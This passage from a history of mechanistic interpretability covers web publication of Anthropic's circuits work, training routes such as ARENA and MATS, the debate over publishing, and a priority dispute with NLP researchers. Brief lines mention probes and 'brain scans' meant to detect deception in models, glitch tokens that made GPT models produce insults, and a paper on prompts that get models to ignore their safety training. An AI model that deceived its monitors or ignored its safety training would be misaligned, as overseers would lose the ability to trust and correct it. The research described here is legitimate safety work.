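| What the format allowed | Interactive figures; explanations of known ideas; code that readers could run | Short, early-stage articles; expert commentary; open discussion | Long reports; interactive figures; informal notes; later comments and corrections |
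| What it lacked | Speed; enough editors for many articles | A requirement for outside review | An independent editor or outside reviewers with power to reject |

Elhage and colleagues used the web format to add videos, exercises and diagrams to the first paper, and readers could isolate individual attention heads in the diagrams. They also included a section for comments and replications, following the example of *Distill*. Olah also used the site for informal notes that would be hard to publish at a conference. One, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, sets out intuitions about the field, and another, *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), describes its long-term goals.

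The authors could also correct their work in public. After publication, they learned that a software bug had distorted a diagram of how strongly attention heads feed into one another. Olah posted the original and corrected versions together and explained that the model had more of these connections than the paper had suggested. Outside readers reported typos and broken links. This openness is useful, but it depends on the authors being willing to publish criticism of their own work.

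A lab that published its own research still had to decide what to release. Olah explained on a forum that Anthropic made this decision case by case, weighing the expected benefit for safety against the risk of speeding up AI development. It had a formal review procedure for difficult cases. Reviewers there considered whether a result was safe to release, whereas outside referees mainly consider whether it is sound and important.

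The site also lacked the neutrality that *Distill*'s editors had valued. They had warned that publishing on one organisation's blog could make a paper seem to belong to that organisation and discourage outside collaborators. They preferred a separate website for each paper. Anthropic's series had its own site, but the only affiliation listed on the first paper was Anthropic.

### Which explanation fits best?

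The founders' views on communication best explain why the work appeared on web pages. Olah was writing a blog and editing the web journal *Distill* before the circuits work began. The research also suited the format, because readers could explore thousands of neurons or attention patterns in an interactive figure but not in a PDF. The founders' views do not explain why companies employed the group, since university researchers could also submit to *Distill*.

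The scarce resource in the work of 2020 was labour, not access to large models. InceptionV1 was already a classic network, small by the standards of the time. *Zoom In* drew on thousands of hours spent studying neurons, and several of its authors built tools for the others. OpenAI could pay for that labour, but so could a university with a large enough grant.

Access matters more for the work on language models. In the first Anthropic paper, Elhage and colleagues analysed only toy models, but they wrote that experiments on large models had informed their ideas. Most of Anthropic's technical staff had contributed to the systems that trained those large models, and the interpretability team had a tool for examining the internals of models of any size. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah discussed why he thought it necessary to work with the largest models.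 Even so, Amodei wrote in 2025 that outsiders could study many parts of the subject without huge computing resources.

Freedom from pressure to publish probably helped, though the evidence is indirect. A young academic who needed conference papers would have taken a risk by spending months on one family of neurons. Olah had a salary and no thesis to finish. But he and Carter still cared about academic recognition, and had founded a journal partly so that unconventional work would receive it.

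Safety aims help explain Anthropic's support for the work more than they explain the original research. *Zoom In* makes its case almost entirely on scientific grounds. The 2021 paper opens with the harmful and unexpected behaviour of large language models and presents reverse engineering as a possible remedy. In a 2025 essay, Amodei hopes that interpretability will eventually work like a brain scan that detects deception and other faults in a model. He also writes that Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from it. The essay is good evidence of the company's aims in 2025, but weaker evidence of how the founders weighed safety against business in 2021.

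University researchers were also studying neurons in these years, so the work did not require a company. In 2017 David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues at MIT presented Network Dissection at a leading computer vision conference. They took images in which people had labelled objects, parts, textures and colours, and measured how closely the area that activated each neuron overlapped with each labelled area. A neuron that responded mainly where there were lamps would count as a lamp detector. Academics were also studying individual neurons in language networks, often with causal experiments.

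Network Dissection produced scores that researchers could compare across networks, which suited an ordinary conference paper. However, it could find only concepts on its list, and it did not explain how a network's weights produced a detector. The Circuits team found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, which helps locate the edges of objects against a blurred background. The team had not anticipated these neurons, and a list of everyday concepts would probably have missed them.

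Amodei thought Olah stood out for trying to understand everything in a network. That effort needed long-term funding, which company managers happened to provide. Academic researchers were willing to engage with the work, though. Before *Zoom In* appeared, Olah had presented its ideas at academic centres including the Redwood Center for Neuroscience in Berkeley, and the team credited neuroscientists with improving its methods.

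Publishing on the web made the work free to read, but newcomers had to piece the material together themselves. In their 2024 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves found that the most accessible introductions were still scattered across blog posts and lists.

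## How did people outside the companies join?

By 2022, a newcomer could start doing mechanistic interpretability without enrolling in a PhD. They could read about it on public forums, ask researchers questions in chat groups, practise on a small model with free software, and then apply to a programme that paired them with a mentor. The people who built this route mostly wanted to reduce the risks of advanced AI and thought too few researchers were working on them.

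### Forums and chat groups

The main forums were LessWrong, a discussion site opened in 2009, and the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site opened in 2018 for more specialised research. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 the community shared most of its research on forums and blogs, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Its members rarely posted papers on arXiv, where machine learning researchers usually release their work. Many came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning altogether. They had often read arguments that language models could one day threaten humanity's survival.

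### Learning on small models

Neel Nanda wrote much of the material that these newcomers learned from. After graduating from Cambridge and doing several research internships, he had worked with Olah at Anthropic, so outsiders learned some of that team's methods from a former member. When the podcast AXRP interviewed him for a February 2023 episode, he was working independently on resources to help the field grow and was about to join DeepMind.

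In 2022 Nanda released TransformerLens, a free software library that loads an open language model and lets a researcher read or change its activations as it runs. His *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* showed people at a weekend hackathon how to use it. The guide had them watch a video about transformers, skim a demonstration of the library, copy it into an online notebook with a free graphics processor, and choose a problem from a list of 200 he had published. *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, a forum tutorial from the winter of 2022, promised to get readers doing practical research in a weekend with at most 50 lines of code, but assumed they already understood how a transformer works.

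The work was cheap because the models were small and public. A chatbot service returns only text, so a researcher who wants to patch activations needs a copy of the model's weights. OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights in 2019. The smallest version has about 124 million, which take up half a gigabyte at four bytes each and fit easily on a processor available at no charge. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which would take up 700 gigabytes, and OpenAI never released them.

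Many experiments also don't require training a model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. A researcher who wants to patch each head in turn for one pair of prompts needs a clean run, a corrupted run and 144 patched runs. A free processor can finish all 146 within minutes, so a beginner whose idea turns out to be wrong can try another the same afternoon.

The drawback of studying small models was that discoveries about them might not apply to large ones. Nanda told AXRP there was little evidence on this yet. His best evidence was the induction head, which his former team first understood in tiny models and then found in every transformer it examined, up to about 13 billion weights.

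Nanda still considered the field unusually easy to learn alone when he updated his advice in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025). He recommended spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before trying anything longer. He wrote that academically minded beginners often make the mistake of reading papers for months before writing any code.

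### ARENA and MATS

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, turned this kind of material into a course. Its founder, McDougall, has also worked on open-source interpretability tools. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was supporting the programme by February 2023. ARENA told applicants that the second run started in London that May, in offices shared with the mentoring programme MATS.

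According to O'Rourke and McDougall's report on the six-week course, participants spent eight days on transformers and mechanistic interpretability. They built a transformer from scratch and then worked through exercises, many adapted from Nanda's. The sixteen people who answered the final survey gave this part of the course a median of nine out of ten both for its structure and for how much it challenged them. The exercises were also free online, and the Slack group for people using them had more than 300 members.

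O'Rourke and McDougall thought that mechanistic interpretability took up too much of the course. They understood why newcomers liked it, since experiments gave quick feedback, many problems were open, and the work required little computing power or prior knowledge. But they also attributed part of its popularity to the amount of teaching material that programmes like theirs had produced. The number of newcomers is therefore a poor measure of how promising experienced researchers considered the field.

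Places have since become hard to get. ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth run, in May and June 2026, up from about 370 for the previous one. Twenty-six people finished the course. Twelve of them held or were pursuing doctorates, so the course now attracts people who want to move into AI safety after starting a doctorate, as well as those who take it instead of one. Participants estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them nearly ten weeks instead of five. One said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

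Newcomers could learn the methods from a course, but they still needed someone to help them choose a problem and notice when a result was wrong. MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, first ran in the winter of 2021–22 and supplied mentors. Its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and seven mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. Fellows worked online for five weeks, then did eight weeks of research under a mentor in Berkeley, California.

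The young field had few experienced mentors, but people could become experienced quickly. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he owed much of his success to luck, because someone who enters a small, fast-growing field at the right time can soon be among its most experienced members. He later supervised MATS fellows, and in his 2025 guide he wrote that people new to the field could often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months of joining his group. He chose those people from a large pool of applicants, so a typical beginner should not expect the same.

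For its autumn 2026 programme, MATS offered fellows $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, as well as housing and meals. It accepted technical applicants with no experience of machine learning. Like a doctoral programme, it provided an income, a supervisor and colleagues, but it lasted ten weeks, with a possible extension, rather than years.

By June 2026, more than 500 researchers had taken part in MATS and had co-authored over 200 papers, according to its call for applicants on the mailing list DMANET (2026). The phage course took 26 years to teach a comparable number, but the MATS total includes people who worked on security, policy and other parts of AI safety. MATS reported that 52% of fellows' presentations in the winter of 2023–24 featured interpretability.

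MATS also surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only 46% of alumni replied, and those who had left the field may have been less likely to do so.

### From a first project to a paper

Bilal Chughtai's MATS project led to *A Toy Model of Universality*, a paper with Lawrence Chan and Nanda that MATS lists under its summer 2022 cohort. They tested the claim from *Zoom In* that different networks learn similar features and circuits by training small networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group. A simple example of this is adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2.

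They proposed that a network represents each element *a* by a matrix ρ(*a*), such that ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). The network can then score each possible answer *c* by the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of

ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*⁻¹)

When *c* is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found signs of this algorithm in the networks' weights and outputs, and tested their explanation by removing parts of the networks. The evidence for universality was mixed. All the networks used circuits from the same family, but which circuits each network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

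The paper appeared in 2023 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. By January 2025 Chughtai worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and was the second author of the long review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues.

Other researchers later reached a contradictory conclusion about the same behaviour in a second peer-reviewed paper, as Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. A third study found that both papers were partly right but that their methods made their results impossible to compare. Chughtai's route into the field succeeded even though the first paper's account was incomplete.

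Two other members of the 2022 cohort, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, published their work as a forum post instead of a conference paper. They described strange tokens that made GPT models malfunction, in one case by reliably producing insults aimed at Watkins. Rumbelow later worked at Leap Laboratories and, like Chughtai, contributed to the review of open problems.

Some alumni created jobs for others. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said in an advertisement for MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Six contributors to the review gave Apollo as their affiliation. McDougall instead joined the companies, spending about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team before moving to DeepMind. MATS and ARENA advertise their successes, so these cases show that an outsider could build a career this way, but not how many tried and failed.

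### Nonprofit research groups

Nonprofits could employ researchers full time without requiring them to teach or work on products. Redwood Research in Berkeley ran a machine learning bootcamp, and ARENA drew on its curriculum. Redwood researchers also worked out the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". ARENA now teaches this circuit as a standard example. Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers, has since joined Google DeepMind.

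In 2022 a Redwood team that included Chan published *causal scrubbing*, a test for proposed explanations of a model's behaviour, in a forum post. The researcher takes every activation that should make no difference under the explanation and replaces it with one from another suitable input. If the model's performance falls sharply, the explanation is missing something.

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a Discord group of volunteers who wanted to build open alternatives to GPT-3, and it later became a nonprofit. For interpretability researchers, its most useful product was probably Pythia, a family of models released with saved copies from many points in training. Outsiders could use these copies to study how a circuit forms, as Olsson and colleagues had done with Anthropic's private models. In 2024 the group also released sparse autoencoders for every layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, so others did not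 have to train their own.

### The dispute over publication

Openness let outsiders join this way, but some people in the same community thought this openness was dangerous, because a better understanding of neural networks might help companies build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. In the AXRP interview, Nanda called this the most likely way for his work to do harm. He mentioned a recent paper on an alternative to the transformer that emphasized a comparison with induction heads, and suspected that the work on induction heads had helped inspire the new design.

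A similar worry prompted the best-known discussion of the question. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* recalled that people on Twitter had been alarmed by a paper on H3, another proposed design, and that this led to a conversation with Hobbhahn. The result was a forum post by Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*

In their post, Hobbhahn and Chan advised researchers to publish low-risk interpretability work widely and to show high-risk work to a few trusted people first. This position is more moderate than Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest when they cite the post as a case against publication. Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledged that interpretability had contributed to very few advances in AI capabilities so far, and that most of those had come from broad insights combined with trial and error. However, they thought this record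 might only reflect how weak the methods still were, since a tool good enough to help with safety would probably help capabilities as well. They also warned that a few publications would account for most of the effect, so five harmless minor papers would not show that a major one was safe.

The post included other researchers' opinions, and readers added more in the comments. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a large community that shared results freely among its members but not with outsiders. Stephen Casper thought that interpretable models were usually less capable, and that it was often better not to do work that was too dangerous to publish. Nanda opposed secrecy and thought that newcomers worried far too much. He wrote that a first project without a mentor was unlikely to produce good research, "let alone accidentally produce a real capabilities advance".

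Much of the disagreement was about how interpretability makes progress. A small closed group might be able to make the important discoveries if progress depends on a few deep insights, but secrecy would greatly slow progress if it depends on tools that thousands of people use, criticise and gradually improve. TransformerLens fits the second view better, though a library for studying small models is limited evidence about how to handle a major discovery.

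A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne wanted to recruit academics into interpretability "aggressively", arguing that they and their students would publish something anyway, and that interpretability was better than work that simply made AI more capable. Elsewhere in the comments, a reader hoped that work as good as Anthropic's transformer papers would draw many researchers into the field. James Payor replied that such attention had a downside, because the papers also gave ideas to people designing more powerful models. Payor preferred invitation-only workshops.

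That would have made life difficult for the newcomers. Payor suggested keeping results within a single research group, but admitted to having no good answer for independent researchers and small organisations, who needed public work to learn from and had to publish their own to get noticed. In the 2025 guide, Nanda called public research a newcomer's best credential. In practice, researchers largely chose openness as those from the community began to submit to conferences. This does not settle whether Hobbhahn and Chan were right about the more powerful methods that might come later.

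### Fast criticism, scattered records

The discussion of the post also shows what forums did well. Authors could publish as soon as they finished writing, and critics could reply publicly on the same page. When one reader misunderstood a remark about Anthropic's aims, the person who made it clarified, and the reader conceded the mistake. Conference reviewers rarely have such exchanges with authors. Newcomers without university positions could also take part on the same terms as well-known researchers.

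Online forums preserved research discussions poorly. Lan and colleagues note that useful replies get buried in Discord servers, and that servers, forum posts and Twitter threads can all disappear. Failed replications and small corrections remain scattered, so newcomers have trouble telling which results still hold. They propose a central platform where researchers could attach such findings to the claims they affect. They had not yet recruited users for it, and they concede that checking other people's work currently brings little prestige.

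The average forum post also had a small audience, Hobbhahn and Chan observed, though a popular Twitter thread could change that. One thread by Nanda introduced many academics to his work on *grokking*, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many researchers in NLP interpretability did not know the new community existed, while its members may have assumed that these researchers were absent from the forums because they were not interested. By 2025 Nanda was advising newcomers that a good blog post took little extra effort to turn into an arXiv paper, which other people would more easily recognise as research.

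## How did the new group relate to earlier research on interpreting language models?

When Anthropic published its first paper on transformers in December 2021, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, had been analysing the insides of language models for at least five years. They had their own workshop and conference track, and had developed early versions of several methods that the newcomers later popularised, which led to a public argument about credit.

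### NLP interpretability before 2021

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, NLP researchers were publishing focused studies of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016. Most of the early work concerned recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. Tal Linzen and colleagues tested whether such a network learns grammar or only common word sequences. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the network has to match the verb to "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet".

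Transformers soon dominated the standard NLP tasks, and many more researchers wanted to know how the models worked. BlackboxNLP, first held in November 2018, immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Many interpretability researchers had previously struggled to find an audience, but in July 2020 the ACL's main conference added a track for their work, "Interpretability and Analysis".

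These researchers had already argued at length about what counts as an explanation. The 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation* reported that very different attention patterns could often lead to the same prediction, so a pattern did not necessarily show why a model gave its answer. Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the conclusion depended on how one defined an explanation and tested for it.

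The workshop is still running. BlackboxNLP (2025) received 99 submissions and accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts. BlackboxNLP (2026) announced a ninth edition in Budapest in late October 2026, alongside the NLP conference EMNLP.

### How two communities came to study the same models

Saphra and Wiegreffe call the split a historical accident. In 2020, machine learning researchers paid much more attention to images than to language. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at that year's ICML cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

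The Circuits approach departed sharply from earlier work in computer vision, but much less from work in language research. NLP researchers were already relating a model's behaviour to its neurons, layers and attention heads, often with causal experiments. Olah's group didn't engage much with these researchers when it turned to language models in 2021. Newcomers then learned the subject from popular guides that often began their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022.

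Saphra and Wiegreffe, who presented their history at BlackboxNLP in 2024, come from the older community and so had a stake in the argument over credit. But they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda, and they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. Some of their account can be checked against what the newcomers wrote at the time. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, the 2022 guide that credited activation patching to the ROME paper, Nanda put probing under the heading "Non-MI Techniques" and warned readers that this was not his main area of expertise.

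### The complaints and the replies

The argument became public in 2023, mostly on Twitter. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on reading and controlling a model's internal representations, but complained that it ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many of the claims in another post had already been published, and that such omissions were "not atypical".

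Michael Saxon thought the ACL was partly to blame. Its rules restricted when authors could post preprints, so junior researchers had a harder time publicising their work than rivals who published at machine learning conferences.

Saphra and Wiegreffe collected these posts as examples, so the posts do not show how many NLP researchers felt the same way. The posts also had different targets. Zou and colleagues had presented their approach as an alternative to studying neurons and circuits, so Belinkov's complaint applied to AI safety researchers in general rather than to mechanistic interpretability in particular.

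Similar criticism came from inside the safety community. Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, wrote a series of blog posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, which Filan (2023) discussed with him on the podcast AXRP. Casper had often heard people advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. He also argued that new vocabulary made older work harder to find. Researchers searching for papers on "superposition", for example, could miss a large literature on the closely related problem of "entanglement".

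Some readers defended the community, replying that groups often study the same idea under different names and that the different perspectives can be useful. They added that a critic can find a forerunner for almost any paper in hindsight. One wanted Casper to produce an older paper that had made the same points and run similar experiments. In response to a more specific complaint about related work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, a member of the causal scrubbing team said the team knew that work well and considered its own method importantly different, but had forgotten to cite the earlier work.

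Nanda responded by seeking more contact with academics. In 2023 he said he was rewriting his work on grokking for a peer-reviewed venue, hoping to interest them in the field. The organisers of BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to a panel at that year's workshop, where participants discussed the divide. Nanda conceded that his community had begun trying to publish at general machine learning conferences but not at specialised NLP venues. Belinkov asked its members to submit to those venues too, arguing that shared conferences would help the field grow even if people disagreed about methods.

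The charge of reinvention can mean that researchers failed to credit an earlier discovery, wasted time repeating it, or repeated a mistake that others had already learned to avoid. The last two failings do more damage to the research itself. How justified each complaint is depends on the method.

### Activation patching

Jesse Vig and colleagues used activation patching in 2020 to study gender bias in GPT-2. One of their prompts was "The nurse said that". They measured the probability that the model would continue with "he", divided by the probability of "she". They then ran the model on "The man said that", copied one neuron's activation from that run into the run with the nurse, and measured the ratio again. If *y* is the original ratio and *y*′ is the ratio after copying, the effect through that neuron is

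*y*′/*y* − 1

For example, if the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the effect is 0.5, an increase of 50%. Vig and colleagues averaged such effects over many prompts. They took the approach from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. The procedure is the same as in the earlier Eiffel Tower example, except for the choice of score.

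In the same year, Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts studied a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They swapped its internal representations between inputs to test whether it stored the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "animal", in a particular place. They published the study at BlackboxNLP, so anyone who followed the workshop could have found it.

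People were therefore wrong to credit ROME with the technique, though the mistake probably didn't start with the ROME team. Belinkov co-wrote both ROME and the earlier paper on gender bias, which ROME cites.

The older researchers were right about who had introduced the basic technique, but the newcomers added to it. The ROME team combined it with a way of editing facts. The researchers who worked out how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John introduced *path patching*. As Nanda explains it, path patching changes an earlier component's output only along the routes that lead to a chosen later component. It can therefore test a connection between the two, whereas ordinary patching affects everything downstream of the earlier one.

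### Sparse coding

*Sparse coding* represents a vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, as a sparse autoencoder does. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied it to word embeddings, which represent each word by a single vector. The word "tie" gets one vector even though it can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Arora and colleagues argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate meanings, and used sparse coding to recover the separate vectors from a shared dictionary of about 2,000 directions. They already called this arrangement "superposition".

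In 2018 Anant Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings to make their dimensions easier to interpret. Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied a related method to a transformer's activations in 2021. By then, language researchers had tried the main components of the new group's later work.

The mechanistic interpretability community knew the mathematics was not new. Nanda introduced sparse coding to readers in 2022 as an existing field. Casper thought *Zoom In* had neglected the literature on entanglement, but he found the discussion of related work much more thorough in Anthropic's 2022 paper on superposition. Even so, an anonymous Twitter user wrote in 2023 that Anthropic should build more on neighbouring mathematics, such as compressed sensing, which reconstructs sparse signals from a few measurements.

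The sparse autoencoders of 2023 were a substantial extension of an old idea, new mainly in how researchers used them. Unlike a word embedding, which is a fixed entry in a table, an activation is a step in a computation, so a researcher can change the strength of a feature in the activations, let the model finish its calculation and see how the output changes. Anthropic and a separate group that included Lee Sharkey both published such work in 2023, and the next year Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

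Ravfogel had a different objection. He suspected that the post he criticised did not need its autoencoder for many of its findings. Testing this requires comparing the autoencoder with simpler methods on the same model, regardless of how old the autoencoder method is.

### Probing

The complaint is strongest for probing. NLP researchers started using probes on neural language models around 2016 and had already discovered how the method could mislead. A powerful probe can learn a task itself, even when the model's activations contain little that is useful for the task.

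In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a *control task* to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model could not have learned these labels, so success would mainly reflect the probe's ability to memorise. They defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

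Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy but also gets 92% of the random labels right. Its selectivity is only 5 percentage points. A simpler probe that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points, so its result is better evidence about the model even though its accuracy is slightly lower.

Other researchers found that many probing methods, unless carefully designed, seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Some responded by penalising complicated probes, and others added causal tests. In a paper at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to adjust a recurrent network's activations partway through a sentence, which improved its choice of singular or plural verbs. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a model's activations and checked whether its predictions changed.

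A researcher who missed this literature could mistake a probe's abilities for the model's. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that newer work with linear probes still has many of the old problems, including the lack of causal evidence. They apply the same criticism to sparse autoencoders, which they treat as probes that need no labels.

The newcomers also had ideas of their own. In 2020 a LessWrong author writing as nostalgebraist introduced the *logit lens*, which applies a model's own output layer to its intermediate activations to show which token the model would favour if the calculation stopped there. The method doesn't require training a separate classifier, which might memorise the answers. But it doesn't show how the model uses the information, and critics have called it a largely incomplete causal explanation. Later researchers applied probes to new questions, such as whether a model represents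 a statement as true.

Nanda came to value probing more. In a 2025 podcast interview with Wiblin, he called himself "a big convert to probes" and described them as simple, boring and effective. By then he wanted tools that could help show whether a system was safe. A probe that reliably detects deception may be useful for monitoring even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. It would still need a good baseline, because a probe that memorises its training examples may fail on new ones.

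### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best evidence that the newcomers found something new. NLP researchers had already described attention heads with regular patterns. In 2019 Olga Kovaleva and colleagues classified the attention patterns in Google's language model BERT. Elena Voita and colleagues found heads in a translation model that attended to a neighbouring word or followed a grammatical relation. They also tested which heads mattered, and could remove 38 of the 48 in one part of the model with hardly any loss of translation quality.

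Researchers therefore already knew about heads that attend to the previous token, the first component of the induction circuit. But earlier studies had mostly described heads one at a time. Elhage, Olsson and their colleagues explained how two heads in different layers work together, and linked their appearance to a sudden improvement during training.

Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that tracing how a model's components interact went beyond existing work, and say that it excited NLP researchers. Some of those researchers have since adopted the approach.

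### Why did older researchers adopt the label?

Despite these complaints, many NLP interpretability researchers began to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe give a half-joking explanation: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The last line refers to university societies where students discuss interpretability and the risks of advanced AI over meals. When Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked people who had not yet started a PhD which area excited them most, the overwhelming answer was mechanistic interpretability. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, had also given the field millions of dollars.

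This shows that the label had advantages, but not that researchers adopted it because of them. Rush's question was an informal poll, and the name also fitted much of the older work. For example, Geiger and colleagues released *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* in January 2023 and later retitled it *Causal Abstraction: A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The new title probably attracted more readers, but it was also accurate. Their theory specifies when a simple causal model faithfully describes a complicated network, which is close to the strictest technical sense of "mechanistic interpretability".

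Others were less convinced that the name marked a real difference. Andreas wrote in 2024 that the distinction seemed to be mainly about the authors' social network. Nanda welcomed the wider use of the term because he was happy to see the field grow outside effective altruism.

### Drawing and redrawing the boundary

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term *boundary work* in 1983 for the ways scientists distinguish science from other activities, often to gain authority, exclude rivals or protect their independence. The distinctions they draw can change with the rival. One of Gieryn's examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was practical and based on evidence when he compared it with religion, but that scientists sought knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with engineering.

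The word "mechanistic" has a similar history. Olah recalled in 2024 that a senior colleague at Google Brain had dismissed all interpretability research because of saliency maps. Olah wanted a term that would set his own research apart from saliency maps, which had a poor reputation, so that such sceptics would reconsider his work.

That contrast was of little use once the group began studying language models. Nanda wrote in 2022 that mechanistic interpretability mostly felt distinct in its culture, research taste and the kinds of evidence people cared about. He admitted that the distinction was fuzzy and the field was arguably part of a broader effort to study the internals of models. Some of the earlier researchers made a different distinction, between people who engaged with the ACL literature and people who did not.

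Boundary work cannot explain the whole split, because many people in the two groups did not know about one another. The idea is more useful for explaining what happened once they met. At first, critics had reason to emphasise how much the newcomers had overlooked. As the label began to attract students and money, NLP researchers had more to gain from a definition broad enough to include their own work. Saphra and Wiegreffe were also doing boundary work when they argued that the older research belonged in the same history, although the examples of patching and probing support their argument.

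### Has the divide lasted?

In late 2024 the communities still met separately. In the slides for their BlackboxNLP talk, Saphra and Wiegreffe said that mechanistic interpretability researchers rarely attended the workshop or ACL conferences, despite invitations. A year later, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka wrote that the clash had led to a productive dialogue, but their account relies on Saphra and Wiegreffe's history, so it is not independent evidence. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also thought academics had not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic".

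Joint research is better evidence that the groups have grown closer. Geiger and Nanda helped write a 2024 paper warning that patching only part of an activation can create an illusion, in which a direction may affect the output during the experiment even though the model does not normally use it. Geiger and other colleagues then wrote a reply arguing that such effects can reveal something real about the model. The disagreement was about evidence, and Geiger had contributed to both sides. In 2025 Geiger also worked with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues. Saphra contributed to the 2026 survey of the field led by Barez and Wu.

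Some authors now define the field to include both traditions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that the name can refer to the community around Anthropic and the Circuits thread, but uses it more broadly to include earlier and parallel work in NLP and computer vision.

BlackboxNLP has changed as well. The 2025 workshop listed mechanistic interpretability first among its topics, and the organisers ran a competition to locate circuits and causal variables in language models. The programme included a paper on Circuit-Tracer, a software library for finding circuits made of features. Two of the paper's four authors, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, had worked on Anthropic's interpretability research. Casper co-wrote another paper in the programme, on how prompts get models to ignore their safety training.

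These papers show that some people move between the communities, but not how many. The 2026 BlackboxNLP workshop also still covered more than mechanistic interpretability, which was one of 16 topics listed in its *Call for Papers* (2026), along with subjects such as the linguistic properties of word representations. The two groups now share many methods and some authors, but the workshop still has its own academic base. All eight named organisers had university posts or were doctoral students, and none gave a company affiliation.

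The older debate about baselines has returned in a new form. The 2026 call invited researchers to reproduce well-known interpretability results, because popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. In a related reproducibility challenge, BlackboxNLP (2026) asked participants to compare published findings with random and trivial baselines and test whether they held for other datasets and languages. NLP researchers had started asking for similar checks on probes several years earlier.

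## How did the work enter conferences and journals?

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, members of the mechanistic interpretability community could have taken their work to BlackboxNLP but preferred general machine learning conferences and their own new workshops. In about three years, the community went from an invitation-only meeting at MIT to a workshop that rejected most submissions.

### Papers at ICLR and a closed meeting at MIT

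Two of the community's first academic conference papers appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Nanda and colleagues studied grokking, and Kevin Wang and colleagues described the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's paper on universality appeared at ICML later that year.

MIT hosted a meeting on 6 and 7 May 2023 that its sign-up form, *Artificial Neuroscience Conference Registration*, described as a conference on mechanistic interpretability. The organisers offered to print accepted posters for free and took requests for hotel rooms and travel money. Saphra and Wiegreffe count the meeting among the invitation-only workshops where the community shared results at the time, though they note that the speakers included established NLP interpretability researchers.

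Mullins treated dedicated meetings as a sign that a group had formed. A meeting whose organizers choose the guests and offer to cover their costs is weaker evidence of this than one that people pay to attend. An informal gathering at ICLR 2024 was more open. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Social*, Sarti and Prakash invited anyone interested in reverse-engineering transformers.

### The first ICML workshop

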